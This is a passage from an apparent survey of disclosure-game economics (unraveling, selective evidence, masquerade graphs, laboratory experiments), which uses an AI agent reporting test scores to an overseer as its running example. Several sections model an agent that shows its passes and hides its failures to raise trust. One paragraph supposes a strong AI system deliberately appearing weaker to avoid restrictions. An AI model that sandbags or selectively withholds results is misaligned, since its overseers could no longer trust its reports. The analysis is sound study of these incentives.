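Full disclosure can also return when the receiver misreads reports. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, by the same three economists, considers normally distributed values and a receiver who reads disclosed reports with random error. As in the model with doubt, the worst disclosing sender gets some of the credit due to better ones because of the error. When the disclosure cost and the typical reading error each equal one standard deviation of the value, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

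### Which equilibrium to expect

At higher costs, the model with reading errors has two equilibria. In the one with more disclosure, raising the cost increases disclosure further. The sender at the threshold will accept a higher cost only if disclosure becomes more valuable relative to silence. This happens if only extremely bad senders remain silent, because the value of silence then falls sharply.

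Several equilibria can also arise without reading errors. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a fixed disclosure cost of 3 and a mixture of two kinds of firm, one typically worth about 2.7 and the other about 7.4. The example has three equilibria, with silence values of about 2.9, 3.7 and 5.8. In the middle equilibrium, too, a higher cost leads to more disclosure.

To choose among the equilibria, they use neologism-proofness, a test Farrell proposed in 1993. Suppose the silence value is 2.9, and a sender could announce that its silence should count as 5.8. The senders who would gain from this announcement are exactly those who stay silent in the 5.8 equilibrium, and their average value is 5.8. The receiver has reason to believe the announcement, so the 2.9 equilibrium fails the test. Only the equilibrium with the highest silence value, and so the least disclosure, can pass. A higher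 disclosure cost then never increases disclosure, at least if it shifts the mix of silent senders towards better ones. Full disclosure passes the test only where no equilibrium with silence exists.

Senders have reason to prefer an equilibrium with a higher threshold, since Smith shows that no type does worse in it. But individual firms don't choose how investors interpret silence, and *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* notes that a large market offers them no obvious way to coordinate. Other selection rules in the literature favour more communication. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction about the effect of a disclosure cost when reports are hard to read, which may help explain why measures of proprietary costs do not consistently correlate with disclosure.

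### Telling cost from ignorance

In their simplest forms, with uniform scores and accurate reading, the two frictions differ in several ways.

| | Known disclosure cost (c) | Doubt about evidence (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure threshold | 2c | √q / (1 + √q) |
| Scores hidden when the friction is 0.01 | Worst 2% | Worst 9% |
| Effect of a very large friction | No disclosure once c reaches 0.5 | Half of informed agents still disclose |
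| Lowest disclosed score | Above the silence value by c | Equal to the silence value |
| Average payoff | 0.5 − c(1 − 2c) | 0.5 |
| Effect of halving the range of scores | Twice the share hidden | Same share hidden |

A cost and a probability are in different units, so equal numbers do not mean equally strong frictions. But we can still compare how quickly concealment disappears as each one shrinks. Halving a small cost halves the share of hidden scores, while halving a small chance of ignorance reduces that share by only about 30%.

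An outsider who later learns the facts about silent senders could tell the frictions apart. Under a known cost, every silent agent has a score below the threshold. When there is doubt about whether agents know their scores, and q = 0.25, half of the silent agents are ignorant, and two thirds of those would score above the threshold of 0.33 if the overseer tested them again. A third of all silent agents would therefore score higher than the worst agents who disclosed. Sometimes the setting rules out ignorance. Smith mentions firms that redact contracts from their regulatory filings, where the firm plainly knows what it is hiding.

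Reading errors provide another way to distinguish the pure doubt model from the cost model. In the pure doubt model, senders always disclose more when reading is noisier. In the cost model, noisier reading can increase or decrease disclosure, depending on the equilibrium, but a higher disclosure cost always has the opposite effect.

Managers' forecasts fit neither simple model. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 19,060 yearly observations of firms whose managers could forecast the next year's earnings. The average forecast was 0.21 standard deviations of actual earnings above analysts' consensus, so managers favoured good news, but they also issued many forecasts far below consensus. A strict disclosure threshold would rule out those low forecasts, but they can occur if disclosure costs are random and known only to the manager.

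The relationship between news and disclosure was weak. The estimated chance of a forecast was about 34% when earnings later matched the consensus and 38% when they came in one standard deviation higher. The estimated disclosure cost averaged 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04. The silence value was −0.11, so silence should lower investors' expectations only slightly.

Those figures imply that about a third of managers had a negative cost, so they would disclose even some news worse than what investors infer from silence. The "cost" must therefore include other motives, such as fear of lawsuits. The spread of the cost is about six times that of the managers' private news, which explains why silence reveals so little. The estimates assume that costs are unrelated to the news. If the two are strongly and positively related, the same data can also fit an average cost below zero.

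## When the receiver does not know how much evidence exists

An agent with a single test score has nothing left to hide once it shows the score, but an agent that has run many tests can show some results and withhold others. If the overseer does not know how many results there are, it can still suspect that a report full of good results omits bad ones.

### Showing passes and withholding failures

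*Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) models this problem for company managers, and *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) restates the model in a simple form. A firm has N independent projects, each of which succeeds with probability r. By the time of the report, the manager has learned each outcome with probability θ. The manager can show investors any of the outcomes they know.

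Suppose the agent in the running example faces ten pass/fail tests, with r and θ both at 0.5, and its payoff is the overseer's estimate of how many it passes. Full disclosure is not an equilibrium. If the overseer believed the agent showed everything, the overseer would treat a missing result as unknown and count it as half a pass. The agent could then raise the estimate by 0.5 for each failure it withheld. In Shin's equilibrium, the sender shows every pass and withholds every failure, which Shin calls the "sanitization strategy".

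The overseer allows for this. A result goes unreported if it is a pass the agent has not seen, which has probability r(1 − θ), or if it is a failure, seen or unseen, which has probability 1 − r. These add up to 1 − rθ, so by Bayes' rule

P(pass | unreported) = r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ).

With both parameters at 0.5, this is 0.25/0.75, or one third. An agent that shows three passes therefore gets an estimate of 3 + 7/3, or about 5.3. The right estimate would be 6.5 if the agent has seen no failures and 4.5 if it has seen four. Agents with few failures to hide are again underestimated and those with more are overestimated, and the average estimate stays at five.

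When θ is 0.9, an unreported result has only a 9% chance of being a pass. When θ is 1, the chance is zero and unraveling is complete.

The overseer may not know θ either. Shin points out that good news then also suggests that the sender is well informed. If θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 and the agent shows one pass, each unreported result has a 31% chance of being a pass. If it shows five, the chance falls to 14%. The agent still gains by showing every pass, but each one makes the overseer more pessimistic about the tests it doesn't report.

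Shin calls the strategy of hiding every failure a caricature of how managers use their discretion, and notes that the model also has more complicated equilibria.

### Choosing the best pieces

Senders often lack room to show all their evidence. A sender that has N pieces of evidence and can show only K of them must choose which to show, so it leaves the receiver partly uninformed even if it doesn't want to conceal anything. Milgrom's 1981 paper also covers this case, and its model has an equilibrium in which the sender shows its K best pieces.

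An agent runs N tests, with independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and can show an overseer one score. The overseer's trust equals the expected average of all N scores. The best score has a mean of N/(N + 1), so a high score becomes less remarkable as N grows. If the best score is b, the other N − 1 scores are spread evenly between 0 and b, with a mean of b/2, so the expected average of all N scores is b(N + 1)/(2N).

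| Tests run (N) | Mean of the best score | Trust after a report of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.46 |

A best score of 0.9 from nine tests is exactly what the overseer expected, so trust stays at 0.5, but the same score from 50 tests lowers trust slightly.

An overseer who underestimates N trusts the agent too much. If the agent runs ten tests and the overseer thinks it ran two, average trust is 0.68 instead of 0.5. If the overseer thinks it ran one, average trust is 0.91. This mistake also gives the agent a reason to run more tests in secret. Overestimating N hurts an agent that ran only one test. If the overseer thinks it ran ten, average trust is 0.28.

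### Selection in the laboratory

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions with 414 students. In each round, an urn was red or yellow with equal probability. A red urn held 45% A balls, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D, while a yellow one held 10% A, 20% B, 25% C and 45% D. The sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then gave a probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when that probability was higher, and receivers could expect to earn more when it was more accurate.

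K was 1 or 3, and N was either equal to K, 10 or 50. Everyone knew both numbers. Participants played 30 rounds with changing partners, and the results below come from the last 15. "Information sent" is the correlation between the urn's colour and the guess of an ideal receiver who knows how senders behave. "Information received" is the correlation between the urn's colour and the receivers' actual guesses.

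| Treatment | Share of allowed balls shown | Information sent (predicted) | Information received | Average overestimate by receivers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 66% | 0.46 (0.44) | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 100% | 0.43 (0.38) | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 100% | 0.38 (0.06) | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| K = 3, N = 3 | 63% | 0.73 (0.69) | 0.59 | 5.2 |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 95% | 0.82 (0.84) | 0.62 | 5.3 |
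| K = 3, N = 50 | 97% | 0.39 (0.22) | 0.15 | 12.1 |

When senders had no choice of balls, they left about a third of the places empty. Some of this is consistent with the theory, since hiding a D is equivalent to showing it, but senders hid more than that. When they had ten balls to choose from, they filled nearly every place and chose good balls. On a scale from 1 for a D or an empty place to 4 for an A, the average report with K = 1 rose from 2.3 to 3.6 as N rose from 1 to 10. Over half of the senders followed the predicted strategy in at least 80% of rounds.

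The theory predicts that with K = 3, reports carry more information when N is 10 than when it is 3 or 50, and senders' behaviour matched this. A larger sample makes good reports less informative, because a sender with a yellow urn can find more good balls to show. But it also makes showing a C more revealing, since a sender who still has to show one after drawing ten balls almost certainly has a yellow urn. With 50 balls, almost everyone can show three As, so reports reveal little about the urn.

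Although receivers knew N exactly and understood selection, they did not discount for it enough. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average when N was 1, which is correct, and at 0.64 when N was 50. If every sender showed its best ball, the correct estimate at N = 50 would be about 0.50, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 99.5% of samples that size.

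Receivers misread concealed evidence about as badly as selected evidence. With N equal to K, they overestimated by 10 to 15 points after an empty report. After a complete report, they overestimated by 5 points when K was 1 and made no significant error when K was 3. Selection caused more error overall because it affected nearly every report when N was large, while receivers saw empty places only about a third of the time when N equalled K. Farina and colleagues can explain both errors by assuming that some receivers take evidence at face value and infer nothing from its absence.

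In most treatments, senders revealed more information than predicted, and far more at N = 50. This was largely due to a minority whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow. They made up 9% of senders with K = 3 and N = 10, and 17% with K = 3 and N = 50. They earned 32 and 51 points per round in those treatments, while senders who played close to the equilibrium earned 60 and 65.

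Deception-averse senders also weaken the case for mandatory disclosure. A rule requiring senders to show exactly K balls would change little when N is large, since senders already do so. When N equals K, the rule would stop senders from hiding bad balls, but it would also stop deception-averse senders from hiding good balls drawn from a yellow urn. When Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for K = N = 1, information received stayed at 0.32 if receivers interpreted reports as before, and rose to 0.34 if their interpretation became correct on average.

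In theory, receivers always gain if senders must show more pieces of evidence, but in the laboratory the gain depended on N. When N was 10, raising K from 1 to 3 more than doubled the information received. When N was 50, the information received fell from 0.23 to 0.15, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why a biased sender admits some failures

If the receiver does not know N, the best-looking report may not be the most persuasive. Suppose the agent from earlier that shows one score is equally likely to have run one test or ten. If agents always showed their best score, the receiver's trust would be 0.58 after a report of 0.9 but 0.61 after a report of 0.7, because the higher score is a stronger sign that the agent picked it from ten. An agent with ten scores would therefore sometimes do better by showing a lower one, so always showing the best score is no longer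 an equilibrium.

Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* (2011) gives another reason for including unfavourable evidence. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes the model, some senders are honest and always reveal everything. Their reports usually contain some bad news, and receivers discount these reports less, so strategic senders include bad news to look honest.

In a small example, agents have zero, one or two failures with equal probability, and are worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0 respectively. Half are honest and report every failure. If all the strategic agents hid their failures, an agent who reported none would earn a trust of 0.575, the average worth of honest agents without failures and all strategic agents. Only honest agents would report one failure, and they would earn 0.7. A strategic agent with two failures would therefore gain by admitting one.

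As more strategic agents admit one failure to hide another, the admission becomes less convincing. In equilibrium, strategic agents with one failure report it. Of those with two failures, a third admit one and the rest admit none. Admitting one failure and admitting none then both earn 0.6. The overseer therefore can't treat an admitted failure as proof of candour.

Without honest agents, both reports would earn only 0.5 in the corresponding equilibrium. There would also be an equilibrium in which nobody admits anything, because the overseer could assume that any agent who admitted one failure was hiding another.

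*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* finds similar behaviour without honest senders. A hedge fund manager can drop the early part of a trading record, and investors don't know when the record began. In equilibrium, managers sometimes include extra low returns by starting earlier than the date that gives the largest surplus of high returns over low ones. If every manager with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty report that managers with only slightly poor records would rather show theirs.

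### More evidence means more skepticism

A reputation for having plenty of evidence harms a sender quite generally. In *Evidence and Skepticism in Verifiable Disclosure Games*, Rappoport (2018) defines a receiver as expecting more evidence if, whenever one type of sender can pass for another by hiding evidence, the type that can hide it becomes relatively more likely. Rappoport proves that the receiver then responds less favourably to every report, whatever value it places on each type. If a change in beliefs does not fit this definition, a receiver that places certain values on the types would respond more favourably to at least one report. The theorem applies to the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

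Raising θ in Shin's model is a change of this kind, as is lowering the share of honest senders in Dziuda's.

The result is less obvious when extra evidence can be good news. In Rappoport's example, an entrepreneur tests new software and reports to an investor, who provides funding equal to the software's expected value. The software is worth 5 if it exceeds expectations, 3 if the test yields no evidence, 0 if users find it inaccessible, and 1 if they find it inaccessible but the engineers add a tutorial. The entrepreneur cannot show the tutorial without revealing the original problem. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the entrepreneur claims to have no evidence in the last three cases and receives 4/3, the average of 3, 0 and 1.

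Now the investor learns that the engineers are better than expected. The probability of no evidence falls to 1/12, while inaccessible software has probability 1/6, software with a tutorial 1/4, and software that exceeds expectations 1/2. Tutorials have become more common relative to unrepaired software, which should help the entrepreneur. But the value of claiming no evidence falls to 1. (Rappoport's text gives 6/5, but the stated probabilities yield 1.)

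We can see why by adding the types to the silent group one at a time. Entrepreneurs with inaccessible software join those without evidence because their software is worth less than that of entrepreneurs without evidence, and together the two types average 1.5. Entrepreneurs with a tutorial then join because their software is worth 1, which is less than 1.5. Each type that joins is worth less than the average of the group it joins, so making that type relatively more common lowers the average.

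Rappoport connects this to the "CSI effect", named after a television series about forensic science. Jurors who know more about forensics expect prosecutors to have more physical evidence and are less likely to convict on any given set of evidence. A prosecutor would therefore prefer jurors who expect little evidence to exist.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor gains by choosing the investigation in advance. Doubt about the amount of evidence can also reduce this gain. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender like the prosecutor who can also run private experiments and report only some of the results. No equilibrium gives the sender the full benefit of the best public experiment if the receiver is unsure enough how many private experiments the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to report selectively after that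 public experiment.

### Passing evidence down a chain

Selective disclosure compounds when each receiver becomes the next sender. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, Antić and Pei (2026) study a chain of agents, such as parents who tell their children stories about the rewards of hard work. Each agent observes one signal about an unchanging state and, with probability δ, also receives the signals that its predecessor passed on. It then chooses which of these signals, if any, to pass on, with the aim of making its successor as optimistic as possible.

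With the urns from the experiment, a B is 1.25 times as likely to come from a red urn as from a yellow one. Suppose agents pass on every A and B and withhold every C and D. Showing one more B multiplies the odds of a red urn by 1.25, but it has a second effect. Between any two good signals there may be a run of withheld bad ones, so another good signal also reveals another possible run. Such runs tend to be longer if the urn is yellow. The second effect multiplies the odds by

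(1 − 0.7δ) / (1 − 0.3δ),

where 0.7 and 0.3 are the chances of drawing a C or D from a yellow and a red urn.

When δ is 0.3, the combined effect multiplies the odds by 1.09, so agents pass on their Bs. When δ is 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 0.96, so passing on a B lowers them. The cutoff is about 0.43. If communication is more reliable than that, agents who follow a fixed threshold pass on only As or nothing at all. Antić and Pei prove that when δ is close enough to 1, agents withhold everything except the most favourable kind of signal.

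In the model with one piece of evidence, by contrast, a sender who is more likely to be informed hides less. Disclosing that piece proves that nothing is missing, which an agent in the chain can never prove. The fixed-threshold result also holds without the chain, for a single sender whose number of signals follows the same distribution.

More selective agents do not necessarily leave their successors less informed. In the most informative equilibrium with a fixed threshold, successors learn more as δ rises, because more of the good signals reach them and the number of good signals is informative. To reach their conclusions, Antić and Pei must exclude some odd equilibria, including ones in which agents pass on Bs but withhold As because successors treat an A as a sign of many hidden Ds. They also assume that each agent cares only about its immediate successor.

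### Can the receiver do better by committing in advance?

A receiver who repeatedly faces senders who withhold evidence might announce a policy beforehand, such as leniency towards senders who admit failures. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) shows that, under certain conditions, announcing a policy beforehand gains the receiver nothing.

In one example, a dean wants to pay a professor as close to market value as possible. Half of the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. If the dean does not commit to a pay rule in advance, professors with good evidence show it and receive 90. The others say nothing and receive 50, their average value.

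The dean might instead commit to a salary for each possible report. To persuade professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean must pay at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so paying them more than the others would move salaries further from what the professors are worth. The dean therefore does best by paying both groups 50, which is what they get without commitment.

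The result requires that every sender wants the highest possible reward, whatever its evidence. The receiver must want the reward to match the sender's value, and the sender must be able to reveal all its evidence. Hart and colleagues also assume "truth-leaning", which means that a sender reveals everything if withholding evidence would bring no greater reward, and that there is a tiny chance it reveals everything even if withholding would bring more.

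Truth-leaning matters because some disclosure games have an equilibrium in which nobody reveals anything. Suppose a few professors have one accepted paper and one rejected paper. The dean could dismiss any acceptance letter by assuming that its owner was hiding a rejection, so nobody would show one. Under truth-leaning, the dean takes an unexpected report at face value, which makes showing an acceptance worthwhile. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* reaches the same outcomes in evidence games from the sender's side, by keeping only the equilibria that survive when groups of types can credibly announce a joint deviation.

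Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent. They argue that a court should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence, since it can't do better by committing to a different policy.

Osun and Ozbay tested the theory with human participants in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment* and found that commitment did make a difference. It raised senders' rewards overall and helped receivers evaluate senders more accurately. They attribute this to lying aversion. Some senders reveal bad evidence even when it lowers their reward, and a receiver who can commit in advance can design rewards that take advantage of this. Like the deception-averse senders in the urn experiment, these participants did not simply maximise their reward, which the theorem assumes senders do.

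The theorem also fails if senders want different things from the receiver. Hart and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of professor. Those without evidence are worth 60 and want the highest possible salary. Those with bad evidence are worth 30 and want a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, both stay silent and the dean pays them 45. But the dean could promise 65 for silence and 35 for bad evidence. Both salaries are 15 away from 50, so professors with bad evidence would be willing to reveal it, and each salary would be 5 above the professor's true value instead of 15 away from it. Without a binding promise, the dean would be tempted to cut the salary for silence from 65 to 60, and professors with bad evidence would then prefer to stay silent.

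## When the sender does not always want to look better

Most of the senders so far have wanted the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. The professors who preferred a salary close to 50 were an exception. For senders like them, "assume the worst" is ambiguous, because the type they least want to be mistaken for may not be the lowest.

### Arrows between types

*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) describes a sender's incentives with a graph. An arrow runs from type A to type B if A would rather have the receiver mistake it for B than identify it correctly. Together, the arrows form the masquerade relation. In the running example, where the payoff equals trust, an arrow runs from every score to every higher one.

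A worst-case type of a group is a member that no other member wants to pass for. The idea goes back to *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997). In the running example, the worst-case type is the group's lowest score. It would still be the lowest if each agent's ideal trust were 0.1 above its score and its payoff fell with the distance from that ideal. An agent with a score of 0.4 would then want to pass for a 0.5 but not for a 0.7. It wouldn't always want to look better, but all the arrows would still point upwards. If the ideal were 0.1 below the score, the arrows would point downwards, and the worst-case type would be the highest score.

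The receiver can sustain full disclosure by attributing any vague report, including silence, to a worst-case type among those that could have made it. A sender who withholds evidence then gains nothing, because the receiver takes it for a type it doesn't want to be taken for. This works if every possible report has a worst-case type and each type can make a report for which it is the worst case. Exact proof of one's type always meets the second condition, but weaker proof can be enough. The seller with six apples only needs to prove that the box holds at least six. Mathis's *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* extends Seidmann and Winter's results to senders who can prove only part of what they know.

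Every report has a worst-case type if the graph has no cycle, meaning no route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. If a finite group had no worst-case type, every member would have an arrow coming in from another member. Following these arrows backwards would eventually lead to a type already visited, which makes a cycle. Conversely, the types on a cycle form a group without a worst-case type.

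### A cycle of two types

Suppose the agent's score is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Its ideal level of trust is 0.6 if the score is 0 and 0.4 if the score is 1, and its payoff falls as trust moves away from that ideal. An agent with a score of 0 would rather pass for a 1, because trust would then be 0.4 too high, whereas proving its score would leave trust at 0, which is 0.6 too low. An agent with a score of 1 would rather pass for a 0, because trust would then be 0.4 too low instead of 0.6 too high.

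Full disclosure fails here however the overseer interprets silence. If the overseer infers a 0 from silence, agents with a 1 stay silent, and if the overseer infers a 1, agents with a 0 stay silent. If the overseer responds to silence with any trust between 0 and 1, that trust is less than 0.6 away from both types' ideals, so both types stay silent.

If both types stay silent, trust is 0.5, and each type is 0.1 from its ideal. This is the only equilibrium if the agent must either show its score or say nothing. If just one type stayed silent, silence would identify it, and the other type would want to stay silent too. Average trust is 0.5, as it would be under full disclosure, but both types gain because their payoff no longer equals trust. The overseer is worse off because it learns nothing.

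This constructed example could describe a weak AI system that wants to seem more capable, perhaps so that its operator will deploy it, and a strong one that wants to seem weaker, perhaps to avoid restrictions. Whether real systems underperform on purpose is an empirical question. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* (Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, 2018) gives a business example. A phone maker that plans to enter the tablet market wants a rival already selling there to think it will stay out, so that the rival doesn't prepare. If the phone maker plans to stay out, it wants the rival to waste resources on defending the market.

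A cycle doesn't always prevent full disclosure, because the receiver may have a response to doubt that every sender likes less than being identified. If the overseer suspended any agent whose score it was unsure about, and both types disliked suspension that much, both would disclose. Hagenbach and colleagues give a similar example in which a receiver who can't decide between two policies keeps the status quo. Full disclosure is then still possible if the sender prefers both policies to the status quo.

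A cycle is also harmless if every report that its members could share can also be sent by an outside type that none of them wants to pass for. Adding reports can then prevent full disclosure, because a new report may be available only to the types on the cycle. Extra reports never have this effect if the graph has no cycles.

### Preferences that rule out cycles

The simplest condition that rules out cycles is monotonicity, which Grossman and Milgrom assumed. If every type prefers to pass for a higher type, a chain in which each type wants to pass for the next can only move upwards, so it never returns to its start.

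*Secrecy, two-sided bias and the value of evidence* (Giovannoni and Seidmann, 2007) uses two conditions. The first is that payoffs are single-peaked, meaning that a sender's payoff rises as the type it passes for approaches some favourite and falls beyond it. The second is that no two types each want to pass for the other. According to Hagenbach and colleagues, Seidmann and Winter's assumptions also imply both conditions.

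To see why this is enough, suppose there were a cycle and payoffs had no flat stretches. With a single peak, each type wants to pass only for higher types or only for lower ones. The lowest type on the cycle must want to pass for a higher one, and the highest for a lower one. So somewhere among the cycle's types, one that wants to move up is immediately below one that wants to move down. The lower of these two wants to pass for its neighbour or a type above it, and in either case the single peak means that it wants to pass for the neighbour. By the same reasoning, the higher one wants to pass for the lower, so each wants to masquerade as the other, which the second condition forbids. The two-type example has single-peaked payoffs but fails this condition.

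Hagenbach and colleagues add another condition, called single crossing differences, which rules out cycles. If a type would rather pass for a higher type than for a lower one, so would every type above it. Suppose that in some cycle type P wants to pass for H, the highest type, and H wants to pass for Q. Since H prefers Q's treatment to its own, single crossing implies that P likes Q's treatment at least as much as H's. P therefore wants to pass for Q directly, and we can remove H from the cycle. Repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of two types, where Q is P itself. P would then have to like its own treatment at least as much as H's, which contradicts its wanting to pass for H.

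If a sender's payoff depends only on the distance between trust and its ideal, it prefers the higher of two levels of trust exactly when its ideal is above their midpoint. Single crossing therefore holds if the ideal never falls as the sender's score rises. In the two-type example, the ideal does fall, from 0.6 to 0.4. Hagenbach and colleagues also apply the condition to debates before a vote. If better news about one alternative never makes any voter like it less, and different people's evidence is independent, there is an equilibrium in which everyone reveals what they know.

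These conditions ensure that full disclosure is an equilibrium, but there may be others. Suppose both types in the two-type example have an ideal trust of 0.4. Only the agent with a 1 then wants to masquerade as the other type, so the overseer can sustain full disclosure by taking silence as a sign of the higher score. There is also an equilibrium in which both types stay silent and the overseer's trust is 0.5. Both are then 0.1 from their ideal, compared with 0.4 and 0.6 under full disclosure.

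Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, find the same conflict over a continuous range of facts. They call a sender conservative if, for some facts, it would rather have the receiver respond as if the facts were at a point where their ideals coincide than have the receiver identify the facts correctly. Partial disclosure can then be an equilibrium alongside full disclosure. The sender prefers partial disclosure, because a sender who withholds evidence in equilibrium could have shown it. The receiver prefers full disclosure, so the two would disagree about which equilibrium to play.

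### Partly shared interests and doubt about evidence

Hummel and colleagues also combine such preferences with doubt about whether the sender has evidence. Full disclosure then fails almost regardless of what the sender wants. Senders without evidence have to stay silent, so the receiver can no longer interpret silence in whatever way would deter senders with evidence from withholding it.

Which scores a sender hides depends on how fast its ideal rises with its true score. The sender compares its ideal with the midpoint between its true score and the silence value, and this midpoint rises half as fast as the score. If the ideal always rises faster than the midpoint, the sender hides a middle range of scores and shows the extremes. If it always rises more slowly, the sender shows a middle range and may hide scores on both sides.

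The cases below use the running example with a 25% chance that the agent has no score. The agent must either show its exact score or stay silent.

| Agent's ideal trust | Silence value | Scores it hides |
|---|---|---|
| As high as possible | 0.33 | Below 0.33 |
| 0.1 above its score | 0.44 | Between 0.24 and 0.44 |
| 0.6, whatever its score | 0.48 | Below 0.48 and above 0.72 |

An agent that wants trust to be 0.1 above its score hides moderately bad scores but reveals very bad ones. If its score is 0.1, it wants trust of 0.2. Revealing the score would put trust at 0.1, which is 0.1 too low, but staying silent would put it at 0.44, which is 0.24 too high, so the agent reveals the score.

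This may explain why some managers volunteer very bad news, which the basic model of doubt cannot. In *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure*, a later version of the work, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2018) cite several studies in which firms were more likely to disclose extremely bad news than moderately bad news. They also quote Warren Buffett's statement that overvaluation of Berkshire Hathaway's shares bothered him as much as undervaluation. They acknowledge that none of the studies formally tests their model. Private disclosure costs could also produce this disclosure pattern.

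Points of agreement can make the amount of disclosure hard to predict. In one 2017 example, the facts are spread evenly between −50 and 50, the sender has evidence half the time, and its ideal rises slightly less than half as fast as the receiver's. The two ideals coincide at about 0.34. In one equilibrium, informed senders disclose everything between about −2.6 and 29.5, which is 32% of the range. In another, they disclose only about 4% of the range, although that 4% also contains the point where the two sides agree.

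### When more trust brings no further reward

The approval game from the start of the report also has a graph without cycles. Agents with scores below the bar of 0.6 want to masquerade as agents above it, and agents above it don't want to masquerade as anyone else. Full disclosure, with 40% of agents approved, is therefore an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which 80% of agents are approved by sending the message "at least 0.2".

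Titova and Zhang show that an outcome in which each type leads to one definite decision is possible exactly when it meets two conditions. No type may do worse than it would by revealing everything, and the receiver must want to make each decision given the average of the types that lead to it. In the approval game, every agent with a score of at least 0.6 must therefore win approval, and approved agents must average at least 0.6, so any approval rate from 40% to 80% is possible.

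Titova and Zhang also show that when the receiver has only two actions and the facts vary continuously, the sender can do as well in some equilibrium as it could by committing to a disclosure plan in advance. The best plan here also wins approval for 80%. This result does not hold for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who faces only two possible facts and whose best plan convicts only some innocent defendants. Without commitment, the prosecutor would always choose the report that leads to conviction, so innocent defendants could not keep getting different outcomes.

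When the receiver has three possible actions, the sender may want to group types that are far apart. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a product's quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A buyer buys nothing if expected quality is below 0.5, the product alone if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the product with an add-on if it is higher. The seller earns 1 from the bundle and 0.5 from the product alone.

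In the seller's best equilibrium, sellers with quality above 11/16 send the same message as those with quality between 1/4 and 5/16. The average quality across both ranges is exactly 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle. Sellers with quality between 5/16 and 11/16 form another group, whose average is 0.5, and sell the product alone. Average profit is about 0.56, compared with 0.375 under full disclosure.

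The threat of disclosure starts to matter if the profit from selling the product alone rises to 0.6. The seller's best advance plan would then put some products with quality above 0.75 in the group sold without the add-on. A seller with such a product could prove its quality and sell the bundle instead, so this plan is not an equilibrium. The best equilibrium earns about 0.609, slightly less than the best plan's 0.6125.

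### When full disclosure never pays

Complete concealment can be an equilibrium if the receiver would use full information to take everything the sender stands to gain. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies a buyer who can prove facts about a product's value to them before a monopolist sets the price. A buyer who proves the exact value gains nothing, because the monopolist charges that amount.

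Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and production is free. In one equilibrium, every buyer stays silent and the monopolist charges 0.5. Half the buyers purchase, the average gain across all buyers is 0.125, and the monopolist earns 0.25 on average. The monopolist attributes any unexpected report to the highest value consistent with it, the worst-case type here, so no buyer gains by deviating. In another equilibrium, all buyers prove their exact values, and the monopolist earns 0.5 on average while buyers gain nothing.

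Buyers and the monopolist both do better than under silence if buyers reveal only whether their value is above or below 0.5. The monopolist then charges the high-value buyers 0.5 and the low-value buyers 0.25. Buyers gain 0.156 on average, and the monopolist earns 0.3125. This is an equilibrium too, because a buyer with a high value can't truthfully claim a low one.

Ali and colleagues prove a general result under three assumptions: the sender never gains from revealing everything, every report has a worst-case type, and small changes in the receiver's beliefs don't disrupt payoffs too much. Equilibria can then come as close as we like to any average payoffs that the sender could produce by committing to an information plan in advance. In the pricing example, buyers' average gain can approach 0.25. Unraveling fails because it requires some type in every silent group to prefer being identified,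 and here no type does.

They conclude that letting insurance customers disclose genetic information could make those customers better or worse off than if disclosure were impossible, depending on which equilibrium follows.

### Cycles in the laboratory

Hagenbach and Perez-Richet tested how people play games with different graphs. Their 354 participants were mostly science students at two French engineering schools. The sender saw two cards, which were equally likely to be both yellow, both blue or one of each, and could show the receiver both, one or neither. The receiver then guessed which of the three pairs it was and earned 3 points if correct. The sender earned 3 points or nothing, depending on the pair and the guess. Each session used one payoff table, which both players could see. After each of the 3,690 rounds, participants learned the result and changed partners at random.

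Receivers guessed correctly 80% of the time in games without cycles and 62% in games with them. A random guess would be right 33% of the time. When receivers saw only one card in a game with a cycle, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two remaining pairs.

Senders who had no wish to masquerade showed both cards about 95% of the time. Those who wanted to masquerade showed both only 5% of the time, with or without a cycle. Silence could not hurt these senders, because they earned nothing if the receiver identified them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much they would disclose if the receiver could interpret silence in a way that left them worse off than the truth would.

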